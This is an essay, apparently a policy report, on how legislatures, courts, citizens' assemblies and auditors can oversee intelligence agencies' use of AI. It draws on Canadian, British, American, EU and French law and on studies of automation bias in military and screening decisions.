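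If the president treated Stuxnet as a covert action and used the exception that limits notice to a few congressional leaders, those leaders may have known about it and been unable to say so, but no full committee would have been told. The president might also have delayed notice or relied on military authority. We can't tell from the lack of public disclosure whether Congress was told, because lawful notice would also have been secret.

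The other two cases are NotPetya, destructive software that Russia released in 2017, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. Neither case can show how a notification duty would work in a democracy. Malik and colleagues accept that no Chinese institution could have reviewed Volt Typhoon.

### Canada's bar as a model

Canada shows how a legislature could protect ongoing operations without excluding them from review altogether. The Parliament of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) lets a committee of MPs and senators review any department's national security activities. A minister can block review of an ongoing operation by deciding that the review would harm national security, but must give the committee reasons and tell it when the danger has passed or the operation has ended.

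While a parliamentary committee was examining the bill, an MP proposed an amendment containing the requirement that the activity be ongoing and the duty to give reasons, according to openparliament.ca. At one hearing, also recorded there, an official suggested that a minister's objection might affect, for example, only a tenth of what the committee wanted to look at. The rest of the review could then go ahead.

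Malik and colleagues would keep this structure but require that the committee receive the record of authorisation within 72 hours, whether or not the minister agreed. The minister could postpone a detailed review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons and lift the restriction afterwards. Someone outside the executive would then hold a record that officials could not quietly lose or rewrite.

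The Canadian model has weaknesses that other countries should avoid if they copy it. A minister's decision to block a review or refuse information is final, and the committee may not challenge it in court. The committee can only express its dissatisfaction in a report. Its annual report must, however, state how many times ministers made such decisions, so the public can see whether they are becoming more common. The prime minister recommends the members for appointment, they can lose their places at any time, and the prime minister can direct the committee to remove sensitive information from its reports. The Act also states that the committee is not a committee of Parliament. One MP, whose speech appears on openparliament.ca, called it "clearly the wrong committee" to hold the government to account for breaches of national security.

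Unlike raids, some AI systems run indefinitely. If a ranking tool runs every night, a minister could call it an ongoing operation and delay telling the legislature for as long as the agency used it. A postponement should therefore expire after a fixed time unless the minister gives new reasons. The 180-day rule for American covert actions would be a reasonable starting point, provided the legislature also limited the number of renewals.

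### Committees at work

A committee also needs staff who can recognise what is missing from a notice. In 2025 Lord Beamish, who chaired Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, warned in a public letter of an "oversight crisis". The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference* reports that his main complaint was that the Cabinet Office controlled the committee's staff and resources, although the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. He accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence.

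According to Beamish, the agencies' funding had risen by about £3 billion since 2013, but the committee's had not risen in proportion. The government had agreed to an emergency increase before the 2024 election but had not delivered it, and he warned that the committee might have to close. The government replied that it was engaging constructively with the committee and that the prime minister had written to its chair.

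Some of the committee's troubles may be its own fault. Dan Lomas of the University of Nottingham told The Record that people did not see it as particularly proactive, though he found its reports valuable. Others complained that the reports added little to what the public already knew, or dwelt on minor matters such as the MI6 chief's Twitter account. More money alone would not make members choose better subjects, but a notice about a specific AI system might help by giving them something definite to investigate.

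Italy's committee has begun to take an interest in AI, and its annual report, presented in August 2026, has a chapter on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. According to Decode39's *Artificial intelligence enters Italy’s national security agenda*, the report lists AI among the areas the committee examined but gives no operational details and recommends no policies. Italian voters can learn from it that elected members are asking about AI, but not what the agencies use or whether the members are satisfied.

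The closest American text to a general duty to notify legislators is Section 705 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate intelligence committee sent to the full Senate in May. It would require the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the US agencies, to send the intelligence committees recurring reports on any novel use of AI before the agencies deploy the technology. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains the bill's eleven sections on AI.

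This is earlier than 72 hours after authorisation, and it covers far more than cyber operations. An American agency that built the ranking tool would probably have to report it the first time. But the committees would get periodic reports rather than a notice of each deployment, and the executive would strongly influence what counts as novel. An agency might extend a familiar tool from two thousand people to two million and argue that nothing about it was new. The committee's summary of the section also does not mention questioning the people who reviewed the system.

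Other sections would help members ask better questions. One would make the director review how the agencies use AI to choose targets for lethal attacks, report to the committees and issue policies to reduce the risks. Another would require a policy of labelling AI outputs that inform lethal targeting, which would partly address overseers' difficulty in recognising AI's contribution. The bill would also require guidance on AI agents. Section 306 would help the few people who can raise an alarm by requiring inspectors-general to give security guidance within seven days to whistleblowers who plan to contact the committees.

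The House intelligence committee approved its own bill in July. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would greatly increase spending on the agencies' access to the most capable AI models for collecting intelligence and cyber operations, and would create a chief AI officer to coordinate their strategy. It would also forbid agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees. ExecutiveGov's summary does not include a duty to report new uses of AI. Committee approval does not make either bill law, so section 705 could be dropped when the two chambers negotiate.

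Members of Congress who have no right to be told of a deployment have to start from press reports. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter that Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia sent to President Trump on 29 October. They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on his use of AI chatbots, including the records he kept, the contracts with suppliers and any past incidents. Most of the letter concerned reports that he had spent hours consulting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, partly about the capture of Venezuela's president.

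They also cited an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed 123 children, and a near-miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. Their letter presented both as examples of the misuse of AI, though on the school strike they said only that Americans had a right to know if a chatbot's faulty advice lay behind it. A notification duty might have given a committee the facts before two of its colleagues had to argue from newspaper reports.

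Raskin and Garcia were the senior minority members of the judiciary and oversight committees, so they could ask for a briefing but could not count on a majority to demand one. Five days later their party won both chambers. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees and can issue subpoenas. But overseers should not have to win an election to learn which systems an agency is running. A notification duty would apply whichever party was in charge.

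### Secrecy, leaks and delay

Governments object that a notice would expose their most sensitive operations. Malik and colleagues reply that it would contain only conclusions, not the evidence behind them. That reply understates the risk, because the scope of the targets may be the most sensitive fact. The port's owners would gain far more from learning that an agent was in their network than from a legal memorandum. A better reply is that American presidents already have to give Congress comparable information before a covert action, and the Pentagon has had to report individual cyber operations since 2017.

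Leaks are a reasonable worry, since each person told a secret can reveal it. In Canada, committee members can be prosecuted for unauthorised disclosures and cannot claim parliamentary privilege, as David McGuinty (2021), then the committee's chair, explained. Under the Parliament of Canada's Act, a prosecutor can use what a member says in Parliament as evidence. The United States could not simply copy this rule, because its Constitution protects what members say in Congress. It relies more on limiting how many people are told.

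The objection about delay is weaker, because nobody has to wait for the committee's permission. An official can send a short notice while the operation proceeds. Even for covert action, where American law normally requires a written finding first, the president can act at once in an emergency and put the decision into a finding within 48 hours.

A three-day deadline may be too slow. An autonomous system could break into a network, do damage and spread to other machines in minutes. A notice sent afterwards could help members prevent the next operation, but not that one. Three days is early enough to matter for software that runs for months. A legislature could require both a report on each new kind of system before anyone uses it, as the Senate bill would, and a notice within 72 hours of each serious authorisation.

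Notice can also help the executive more than the public. If members learn of an operation and do nothing, the government can later tell its critics that the committee knew. A member who thinks a lawful system is wrong can protest privately to the minister, or try to persuade the legislature to cut the system's funding or let the legal power to use it expire. But the member could not tell most colleagues what they would be voting against.

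## The case for public bans and public decisions

A committee member who learns of a lawful AI system and objects to it can do little while voters and most other legislators know nothing about it. People who want public bans think every arrangement that relies on insiders with security clearances has this defect. They argue that insiders entrusted with a secret cannot consent to it for the public, because voters never learn what the insiders accepted. They want the legislature to ban the most dangerous uses of AI through published laws, and the public to help decide which other uses are acceptable.

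Agencies could still keep their operations secret, including the names of suspects and the technical details of a system. The public would decide what kinds of things an agency may do, including whether it may score every resident of the country.

A ban written into law also lasts longer than a promise from the executive. In June 2026, President Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum that replaced the directive behind President Biden's list of forbidden uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A supplier's ban on the same uses, such as Anthropic's, can be removed in a contract negotiation.

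### Why secrecy defeats the usual remedies

The usual remedies for harmful AI are to ask people before using their data, tell them what the system concluded about them, let them challenge that conclusion, and let outsiders check how the system works. In *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, Ross Bellaby (2024) argues that intelligence work blocks all of these remedies and that AI makes the harm worse.

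Bellaby first argues that someone who posts photographs for friends has not agreed to let an agency put them in a face-matching database, even though anyone can see them. He thinks agencies should need informed consent, as doctors do, because the state can use what it learns to arrest or detain people. But an agency that works in secret can't ask people for consent.

AI can also infer a person's religion, politics or sexuality from combined records, and the person cannot correct the inference if they do not know an agency has made it. Bellaby cites research in which postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to re-identify people in anonymous data with 87 per cent accuracy.

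The agency's own staff may not notice the mistake either. In one study, a program for spotting curtains looked for a bed first, because most of the curtains in its training images were in bedrooms. An outsider might catch a shortcut like this, but Bellaby argues that colleagues inside a closed organisation may treat criticism as disloyalty and trust a result because it came from mathematics. If the agency then watches the group the software picked out, it will find more suspicious behaviour there and may take this as proof that the software was right.

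The argument about consent goes too far if it applies to everyone, because no agency could ask a suspected bomber for permission. Bellaby accepts that intelligence work needs some secrecy. Much of his evidence about biased predictions comes from policing, including software that disproportionately predicted crime in Black and working-class neighbourhoods. It does not show how often intelligence agencies' models make similar mistakes. His point about remedies is stronger because, even if such mistakes are rare, an innocent person whom the ranking tool flags has no way to contest the score.

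Bellaby wants explicit rules on whose data agencies may collect, limits on the kinds of analysis they may do, and a duty to tell people afterwards how agencies used their data. He does not call for outright bans, but he would move agencies away from judging people by characteristics such as race, religion or appearance. Supporters of bans add that if individuals cannot consent to secret surveillance, the public has to consent in general terms, through a law that people can read. On this view, an agency should not have a power that the government is unwilling to describe in that law.

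### A separate branch with the power to stop

In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a paper for a 2024 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes institutions that could put this idea into practice. He starts from the claim that AI systems are political. Using a fraud detector in a welfare office, for example, can settle a dispute about who deserves help without a vote. Engineers and standards bodies usually make such choices among themselves, but he thinks the public should make them.

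Bogiatzis-Gibbons's "weak" form of democratic control covers only the state's own use of AI and has three requirements. The first is that citizens know which systems the state uses. The government would publish a register of each system's purpose, capabilities and data source, without waiting to be asked. He accepts that an agency may need to delay telling people that it has put them under surveillance, but he sees no democratic justification for hiding an entire system's existence. Foreign states are often more likely than citizens to discover a hidden system, and people can't debate whether a system is legitimate if they don't know it exists.

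The state would also need specific legal authority to use a system or a range of systems. A public body can buy word-processing software under its general powers because the software does not change what the body does. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks predictive software does, so a legislature should have to expressly authorise its use, with more detailed rules for more serious uses. This contradicts the view that general law on intrusion is enough.

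Finally, a body independent of the executive would enforce the rules. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes this idea from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government to audit, censure and impeach officials. Sun feared that legislators would overuse these powers against a president from another party and never use them against one of their own. Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, which can also require corrective measures. Within limits set by law, a similar body for AI could stop the use of a system, restrict where an agency deploys it, or order changes to its design.

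Few countries would rewrite their constitutions for this, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests a more modest alternative. The legislature would appoint the board of an independent agency and could remove its members only for good cause. The board could issue a stop order, which most watchdogs cannot do. Its members would still be vulnerable to dismissal in the United States, where Supreme Court rulings have strengthened the president's power to remove officials.

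Under these rules, the ranking tool would appear on a public register and the agency would need a statute allowing it to score residents. The register's usefulness would depend on what its entries disclosed. Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that many entries in Helsinki's and Amsterdam's public registers of AI systems lacked even basic figures on accuracy or fairness. An intelligence agency would have more reasons than a city to leave such figures out.

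### Decisions by the people affected

"Strong" control extends to private companies' systems and gives people a more direct say than an election does. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence, question experts, deliberate and then decide. A national assembly would decide the general purposes for which anyone may use AI and the values it should respect. Further assemblies would meet periodically to consider whether the technology had changed enough to reopen the debate. Other bodies would then set rules for particular fields, such as policing or children's social care, with members drawn from the groups affected.

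Their decisions would be binding, because he thinks governments can otherwise use public participation to dispose of complaints. Members would not have to choose training data or accuracy measures. He would mainly give the public control over which uses are permitted, rather than technical control of a system, such as directing a robot. Experts would have to answer hostile questions from other experts, so that one group of specialists could not steer the result.

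Bogiatzis-Gibbons did not design this for intelligence agencies, and the people they affect are harder to identify. An assembly on care homes can include residents, relatives and staff. An assembly on the ranking tool could include members of communities that expect to be over-represented among the people it flags, but nobody could identify in advance the people it will wrongly flag. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also thinks states are very unlikely to give votes to non-citizens, which would exclude foreigners whose messages an agency intercepts.

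### The exclusions in European law

The European Union has banned some uses of AI in published law, but not for national security work. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an agency. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

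The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to the Act's preamble, a system that a state built for national security comes under the Act if someone uses it for ordinary policing, even temporarily. The Act would therefore not cover the ranking tool while only the security agency used it, but would if the agency shared it with the police for routine crime. However, the Act does not define national security, and the government that wants to use a system is the first to judge its purpose.

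The other exclusion is in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is also open to countries outside Europe. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and national defence is outside the treaty altogether.

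"Related to" is a looser test than "exclusively", so this exclusion could reach further than the EU's. It is optional, however, and comes with the understanding that the activities will comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. A government could join the treaty and either apply all of it to its intelligence agencies or leave them out.

France led the campaign for the EU exclusion. The journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the armed forces. Eight other governments, including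 those of Italy, Sweden and Finland, backed France when the ambassadors discussed the matter again. The European Parliament had resisted, and an unnamed source there called the exclusion one of the toughest battles of the negotiations.

The legal argument for the exclusion is that the EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". France also opposed strict bans elsewhere in the Act for practical reasons. It wanted the police to be able to search for a person by a visible sign of religious or political belief, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism. It also warned that companies might move to places with weaker protection for rights. The policing argument is a serious one, because a symbol may be the only thing that witnesses noticed about an attacker.

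Police officers lobbied for exceptions of their own. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a report for the campaign group Statewatch, describes an informal group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board. According to an EU document Jones and Lanneau obtained, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to a duty to publish which AI systems the police use. The Council represents the member states' governments in EU law-making. The report covers police and border agencies rather than intelligence services, but its evidence supports the general complaint that officials weakened a public law in private.

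Lawyers disagree about how much the AI Act's exclusions matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exclusions will have little practical effect because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that those protections mostly apply after a violation, and that the people affected may lack the means or the trust to complain. Ekker is right that excluding a system from the Act does not make it lawful. But exclusion lets an agency avoid the Act's checks before deployment, which are the part of the Act that would help people who never learn of the harm.

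The EU's Court of Justice has also narrowed what governments may do in the name of national security. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) explain in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that the court's rulings on telephone and internet records required a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". They leave open whether those rulings extend to AI.

Governments have stretched the term "national security" far beyond its usual meaning. In 2018, a Spanish group asked for the source code of software that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and the government refused on grounds of national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that reason and ordered access in 2025.

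### France's algorithms

France, which fought hardest for the EU exclusion, had already written algorithmic surveillance into its public law. It passed its Intelligence Act in July 2015, six months after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The Act lets intelligence services run algorithms on the networks of telecoms operators and internet companies to look for patterns that may reveal a terrorist threat.

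The algorithms may examine data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when, but not what people said. Since 2021 they may also examine the full addresses of web pages, which often show what someone was reading and can contain the words of a search. This weakens the distinction between data about communications and their content. Prabu and Wisniak write that the monitoring now covers websites, messaging apps and web searches.

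The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an independent commission, the CNCTR, gives its opinion. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must report how many identifiers, such as telephone numbers, the algorithm flagged and how relevant they were. The algorithm flags identifiers without revealing who is behind them, and the service needs a further authorisation to find out. Until 2021 the prime minister could overrule the commission. Since then, a negative opinion has sent the case to France's highest administrative court, which has 24 hours to decide.

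This is better than the invented ranking tool because a public statute describes the technique, someone outside the services examines each algorithm, and the number of people an algorithm flags affects whether it may continue. The commission also gives its opinion before the search begins.

The law's time limit did less than its supporters might have hoped. Parliament approved the algorithms for detecting terrorists, as an experiment that would end in December 2018. In 2017 it extended the experiment to the end of 2020, and later to the end of 2021. In July 2021 it made the power permanent and extended it to cover web addresses. In 2024 parliament allowed the services to use algorithms against foreign interference as well, again as an experiment.

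The 2015 Act required the government to report to parliament on the experiment by June 2018. In October 2017, before that report was due, parliament voted for the first extension and moved the report's deadline to 2020. The services had only just begun to use their first algorithm, so there was little to report, but legislators still extended the power without evidence that it worked.

France's parliamentary intelligence committee may not examine running operations, so even its cleared members cannot freely monitor an algorithm while it is in use. The committee still supported wider use of the algorithms, calling foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". Prabu and Wisniak call the algorithms' precise scope and safeguards opaque. To judge this power for themselves, French voters would need to know how many people the algorithms flag and how many of those turn out to be dangerous.

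One country's experience shows that passing a public law is not enough for public consent if the evidence for renewing it stays secret. A stricter sunset clause would end an experimental power unless the government published the results first. The case does not prove that experimental powers always become permanent. Legislators may have renewed this one because they were satisfied with what they heard in private.

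### What campaigners ask for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, comes closest to demanding an outright ban for security agencies. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the EFF opposes any use of generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, for mass government surveillance. He said such a model could infer someone's link to a mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during prayers. Guariglia argued that AI removes the protection people used to have because following anyone took a lot of work, and that secrecy keeps lawmakers and the public from learning when a model is wrong.

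He did not object to models specialised for narrow tasks, such as finding security flaws in critical infrastructure. He asked Congress to write a statute on classified information, so that the executive would no longer decide almost alone what to keep secret. He also urged Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government buying digital data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it did not become law.

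British campaigners put more emphasis on conditions than on bans. Privacy International's *response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) called for narrow exemptions and for published human rights assessments at every stage of a system's life. The group wanted judges and Parliament to be able to oversee the use of AI, and overseers to be able to audit systems regularly, even when a supplier claims that its software is a trade secret. It wanted these protections to cover everyone in the country, not only citizens. In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, Privacy International added that governments must stop using national security law to evade scrutiny.

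The Open Rights Group, another British organisation, has a more detailed plan for public bodies in general. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) proposes sunset clauses for high-risk systems and separate authorisation for each use. An agency would need new approval to move a tool from one task to another. France's algorithms spread to new tasks in this way, although parliament approved the changes. An authority answerable to Parliament would enforce the rules. The paper would let public deliberation decide which systems to forbid, but suggests discussing a ban on any system whose engineers cannot explain its outputs. Applied strictly, this ban would rule out nearly every large language model, including those that translate foreign documents. A ban on acting against a person because of an unexplained output would be easier to defend.

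Jones and Lanneau, writing for Statewatch, make the most modest request. They want the bodies that develop AI for European police and border agencies to publish their agendas, minutes and other documents. The public could then object before officials had settled on a system, though publication alone would not stop one.

None of these groups trusts agencies to regulate themselves, and neither does Duncan in *We need to stop the spies abusing Silicon Valley’s runaway AI*. The groups differ on whether to ban a use or allow it under conditions. Conditions adapt better to new technology, but insiders have to apply them in each case, usually in secret, whereas a ban leaves insiders fewer decisions to make.

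### What a published limit gives away

Governments object that adversaries can use published limits to avoid detection. This is a good objection to some limits. If a statute forbade an agency to examine traffic from a named messaging app, plotters would use that app. The objection is much weaker against a ban on scoring every resident or on using religion as a sign of danger. A plotter who knows that the agency may not rank the whole population still doesn't know whether it is watching him for another reason.

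The French law gives a rough idea of how much a government can disclose. It names the kinds of data that algorithms may examine but not the patterns they look for. A careful terrorist may change his habits after reading the law, but France has kept and extended the power, so presumably its services still find it useful. The United States also published its list of forbidden uses in 2024.

Another drawback of a ban is that it still applies in emergencies that legislators did not foresee. They can write exceptions, but these tend to grow. The EU restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, then allowed it for 16 kinds of crime, including environmental crime. According to Maggiore and colleagues, several governments wanted dozens more. An exception that a legislature must approve separately and that expires within weeks would be harder to make routine.

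### Detecting a breach

A ban on a secret activity cannot be enforced if nobody can detect a breach. Guariglia objects that secrecy hides a model's mistakes, but the same secrecy could hide surveillance that violates the ban he proposes.

Supporters can reply that a clear ban makes it easier for people inside the agency to object. A lawyer can refuse to approve a forbidden use without arguing about proportionality, and an analyst can report it without having to persuade an inspector-general that it was excessive. A ban also gives judges a rule to apply if a case reaches them. Some cases have reached court and led judges to strike down surveillance systems.

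A ban on buying data is much easier to enforce than a ban on making certain inferences, because purchases leave contracts and payments that an auditor can find. If a law forbade the ranking tool to use religion, the agency could delete that column from its records, and the model could still learn much the same thing from where people's phones are on Fridays. An inspector would have to test whether the tool flagged innocent Muslims more often than other innocent people, which requires access to the software, its results and reliable information about people's religion.

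The wording of a ban also matters. A statute that banned "mass surveillance" would be as open to dispute as a supplier's contract that used the same words. A ban on ranking people for investigation without a prior reason to suspect them leaves less to dispute, because it describes what the software does.

### Assemblies, secrets and polls

Citizens' assemblies have a longer record on subjects such as climate policy than on secret ones. Members without clearance could not see how a system performs, and the agency would supply much of the evidence. The agency could describe the attacks a tool prevented while keeping the tool's failures classified. The assembly might then approve a programme its members did not understand, and the government could claim public consent for it.

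Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes letting the public decide on purposes and values. An assembly can do this without seeing operational secrets. Its members could consider an invented tool with realistic figures. They could discuss, for example, whether they would accept 20,000 false alarms to find 180 plotters, and whether their answer would change if a false alarm led to a search at an airport. Former officials and civil liberties lawyers could question one another's evidence in front of them. The assembly could say which uses should be banned, but it could not tell whether an existing system follows the rules.

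Binding decisions by an assembly are harder to justify. Voters cannot remove the people who served on it, so it fails Benn's last question even more plainly than a minister does. An assembly might also approve of watching an unpopular minority, as an elected majority might. The law could instead require the legislature to debate an assembly's proposals and vote on them in public by a fixed date. Legislators would then have to defend their votes at the next election, and courts could still protect individual rights.

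Opinion polls suggest that the public wants stricter rules on AI in general. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a YouGov survey in which 87 per cent of respondents in Britain would back a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. He also cites a British survey in which 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Bellaby quotes Pew Research Center figures showing that 71 per cent of people in the United States were concerned about how the government uses data about them and 77 per cent did not understand what it collects.

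These are answers to broad questions about AI and data, so a legislature cannot infer from them whether people would accept a security agency using a particular tool. Someone who wants safer chatbots may be happy for MI5 to use AI against terrorists. Support would probably also depend on whether a pollster described the ranking tool as a way to find plotters or as a nightly score for every resident. Both descriptions are true, and people who had time to consider both, along with the error rates, would give a more useful answer than a poll.

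## Whether people inside and outside the agency can check what an AI system did

A public ban, a notice to a committee and an inspector's visit are of little use if nobody can find out what the software did. A government that decides alone has the same problem, because a minister cannot answer for a system that the agency's own staff do not understand. The analysts who read the output have the first chance to catch a mistake. Outside reviewers usually start months later and rely on whatever records the agency kept.

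### Ten thousand flags

Suppose an agency screens one million people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its tool catches 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, so it flags 99 threats and 9,999 innocent people. At five minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 840 hours, a full week's work for 24 analysts. Five minutes is enough to read a summary and perhaps look up one other record.

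For every real threat, the analysts read about a hundred files on innocent people. An analyst who rejected every flag unread would be right 99 per cent of the time and would miss all 99 threats. An analyst afraid of missing a plotter might pass on nearly every flag, putting thousands of innocent people under closer surveillance. In both cases the agency could truthfully tell a committee that a person had reviewed every flag.

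Reviewers also see only the people the tool flags. Nobody opens the files of the other 989,902, one of whom is a threat. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the same problem in military targeting, where software determines which options reach a commander.

### How far people defer to a machine

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

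People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow AI advice. The estimated chance of switching after receiving it was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

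In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all trials in those rounds, including many in which the AI was right, cadets wrongly switched to its answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

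The cadets switched nearly twice as often when their adviser was well tested, whether it was a person or an AI. Their training may explain this, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years later.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates people's distrust. The paper counts 516 trials for the cadets, which is roughly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to switch.

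Deference was far greater in an experiment where participants could not check the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall how one of the images had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The researchers designed the task to make the decision feel grave, not to simulate real targeting.

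The largest study of serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found the opposite tendency. It showed 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that more detailed information removed the difference, and warns against relying too much on one study. The experiment compared trust in the two sources, so soldiers who trusted the system less might still have approved strikes they should have refused.

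A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the soldiers took more care because researchers were watching. The reader contrasted the result with reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. At 20 seconds a flag, the invented agency could clear its whole queue in 56 hours, so a manager short of staff would be tempted to allow reviews that fast.

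People with experience of a task seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, while all four of the others used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. But a computer's output can also sway experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers secretly shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners still spent more time on the prints that appeared to rank highest.

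These rates do not apply directly to the screening tool, but they suggest how many people could be affected. If analysts wrongly confirmed 8.3 per cent of the false flags, as the cadets might, about 830 innocent people would face further investigation. At the 58.3 per cent rate in Holbrook's experiment, about 5,800 would. Analysts with a queue of flags may be closer to the second case, because they see the tool's result first and often have no separate evidence to compare it with.

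An agency can measure this. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An intelligence agency could slip files it knows are harmless into the queue and count how many its analysts wrongly confirm. It could also hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion. Explanations from the software are a less certain remedy. They made the Israeli personnel evaluate its advice more thoughtfully, but Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

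### When the reviewers are gone

Agencies may lack the money for human review. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department monitored its networks continuously.

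The Agriculture Department is a civilian body, so his remark is not evidence that any security agency has given up human review. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported human review at the same event, and Horsley found that New Zealand's agencies did not rely on AI outputs to make decisions. But an intelligence agency that loses staff faces the same choices as the Agriculture Department. It can check fewer flags, spend less time on each, or raise the score that triggers a flag and miss more threats.

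### The records an auditor needs

An outside auditor has a harder job than the analyst, because the data and the software may both have changed by the time of an audit. Britain's professional standards already require intelligence analysis to be "auditable". GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned a study, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which warns that opaque models make this standard hard to meet, above all when one model's output becomes another's input. The study also cites research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models grew less accurate over time, as the world came to differ from their training data.

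Suppose the screening tool flags a woman in March, police search her at an airport in June, and she complains the following year. To find out what went wrong, an auditor would need the records in this table.

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The version of the model, its settings and the score that triggered a flag | Whether staff were using the system that the agency had tested |
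| The data about her as it stood in March | Whether the flag rested on a false record or one that the agency held unlawfully |
| Test results, with error rates for different groups | How many mistakes the agency expected, and whom they mostly affected |
| The output, what the analyst saw and how long the analyst spent on it | Whether the review was more than a click |
| Each later decision and the name of the person who made it | Who turned a flag into a search |
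| For an AI agent, its instructions and every action it took | Whether it went beyond what an official had approved |

Engineers can keep some of this in a model card, a standard record of a model's training data, limitations and intended use. The test results and dated logs matter more because the woman's complaint is about what happened to her, while a model card describes what the developer intended. If the agency rents a commercial model, the auditor also needs the right to question the supplier.

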